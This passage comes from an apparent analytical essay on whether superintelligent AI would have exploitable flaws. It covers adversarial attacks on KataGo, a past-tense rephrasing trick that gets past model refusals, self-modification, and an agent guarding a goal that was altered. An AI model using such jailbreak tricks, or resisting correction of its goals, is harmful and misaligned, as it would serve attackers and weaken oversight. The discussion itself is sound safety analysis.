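Because X is at least $8, switching seems to be worth at least $2, so the agent pays $1 to switch. The same reasoning then applies to the new envelope, and the agent pays again. Casper notes that an agent could escape by seeing that the two envelopes are in symmetrical positions, which a superintelligence would presumably see. The example shows that a mistake in an agent's reasoning can stay hidden until someone designs a situation that exposes it, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would make this mistake.

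*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, an essay from January 2025, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that people learn how to do things mostly by trying and failing, and that theory largely records the results. A superintelligence that attempts something radically new will have no existing knowledge to rely on, so it will sometimes fail. This is a good reason to doubt that any system is infallible, but it predicts mistakes at the limits of the system's ability, and a superintelligence might easily be able to handle ordinary human trickery.

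One reader replied that mistakes would almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence, because the system could simulate the world from atoms up to people and test its plans there. The reader accepted that the system couldn't simulate a mind smarter than itself without building that mind. This limit wouldn't help a human swindler, whose mind is simpler than the system's. But simulating a person requires information about them, and an anonymous email provides very little.

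It is more plausible that unaided people couldn't find a flaw in a superintelligence. Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest this, as does the ring attack on KataGo, which a program found and people then copied. However, people sometimes find attacks that automated methods miss. Panfilov and colleagues give the example of putting a forbidden request in the past tense, and say such tricks often work on other models too. With millions of people trying, one might find a flaw by luck. Whether unaided people could find a flaw also matters less in practice than it seems to, because determined attackers would use whatever AI they could get.

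Whether a superintelligence would notice and recover depends on the harm and on what its developers let it do. A system with a lasting memory and permission to change itself would have the means to fix a weakness and, if Omohundro is right, would want to. Casper agrees that knowing about a flaw can be enough to cure it. He adds that most of the flaws he describes would tend to disappear if a system designed its own successor, since even an agent that makes decisions in a faulty way can often see that another way would serve it better. Resetting the system or running frozen copies of it would remove much of this ability. The repaired versions of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested kept losing to new adversaries, but KataGo couldn't reflect on its defeats, and a superintelligence presumably could.

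Some harm leaves no chance to recover. Goertzel points out that a company can detect a software breach and patch the hole, but nobody can patch a pathogen after its release. An attack on a system's goals could be just as lasting. If the arsonist changed the book-loving agent's goal to burning books, the agent would have the same reason to protect its new goal as it had to protect the old one.

### Exploitable systems can still be powerful

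A superintelligence with a weakness that people could exploit might still be far more powerful than they are. In the discussion of *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, one reader asked whether errors like the one in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem do much to help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. The essay's author replied that they had not meant to suggest that mistakes would make a superintelligence safer. They thought mistakes would make it more dangerous, because it could kill people by accident, for instance by getting some very advanced physics wrong, as well as overpower them on purpose.

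An exploitable weakness adds the danger that someone else will direct the system's abilities. A commenter in the same discussion predicted that within a couple of years millions of people would give AI systems nearly unrestricted access to their email, social media and bank accounts, and saw little reason to expect those systems to be much harder to jailbreak than earlier ones.
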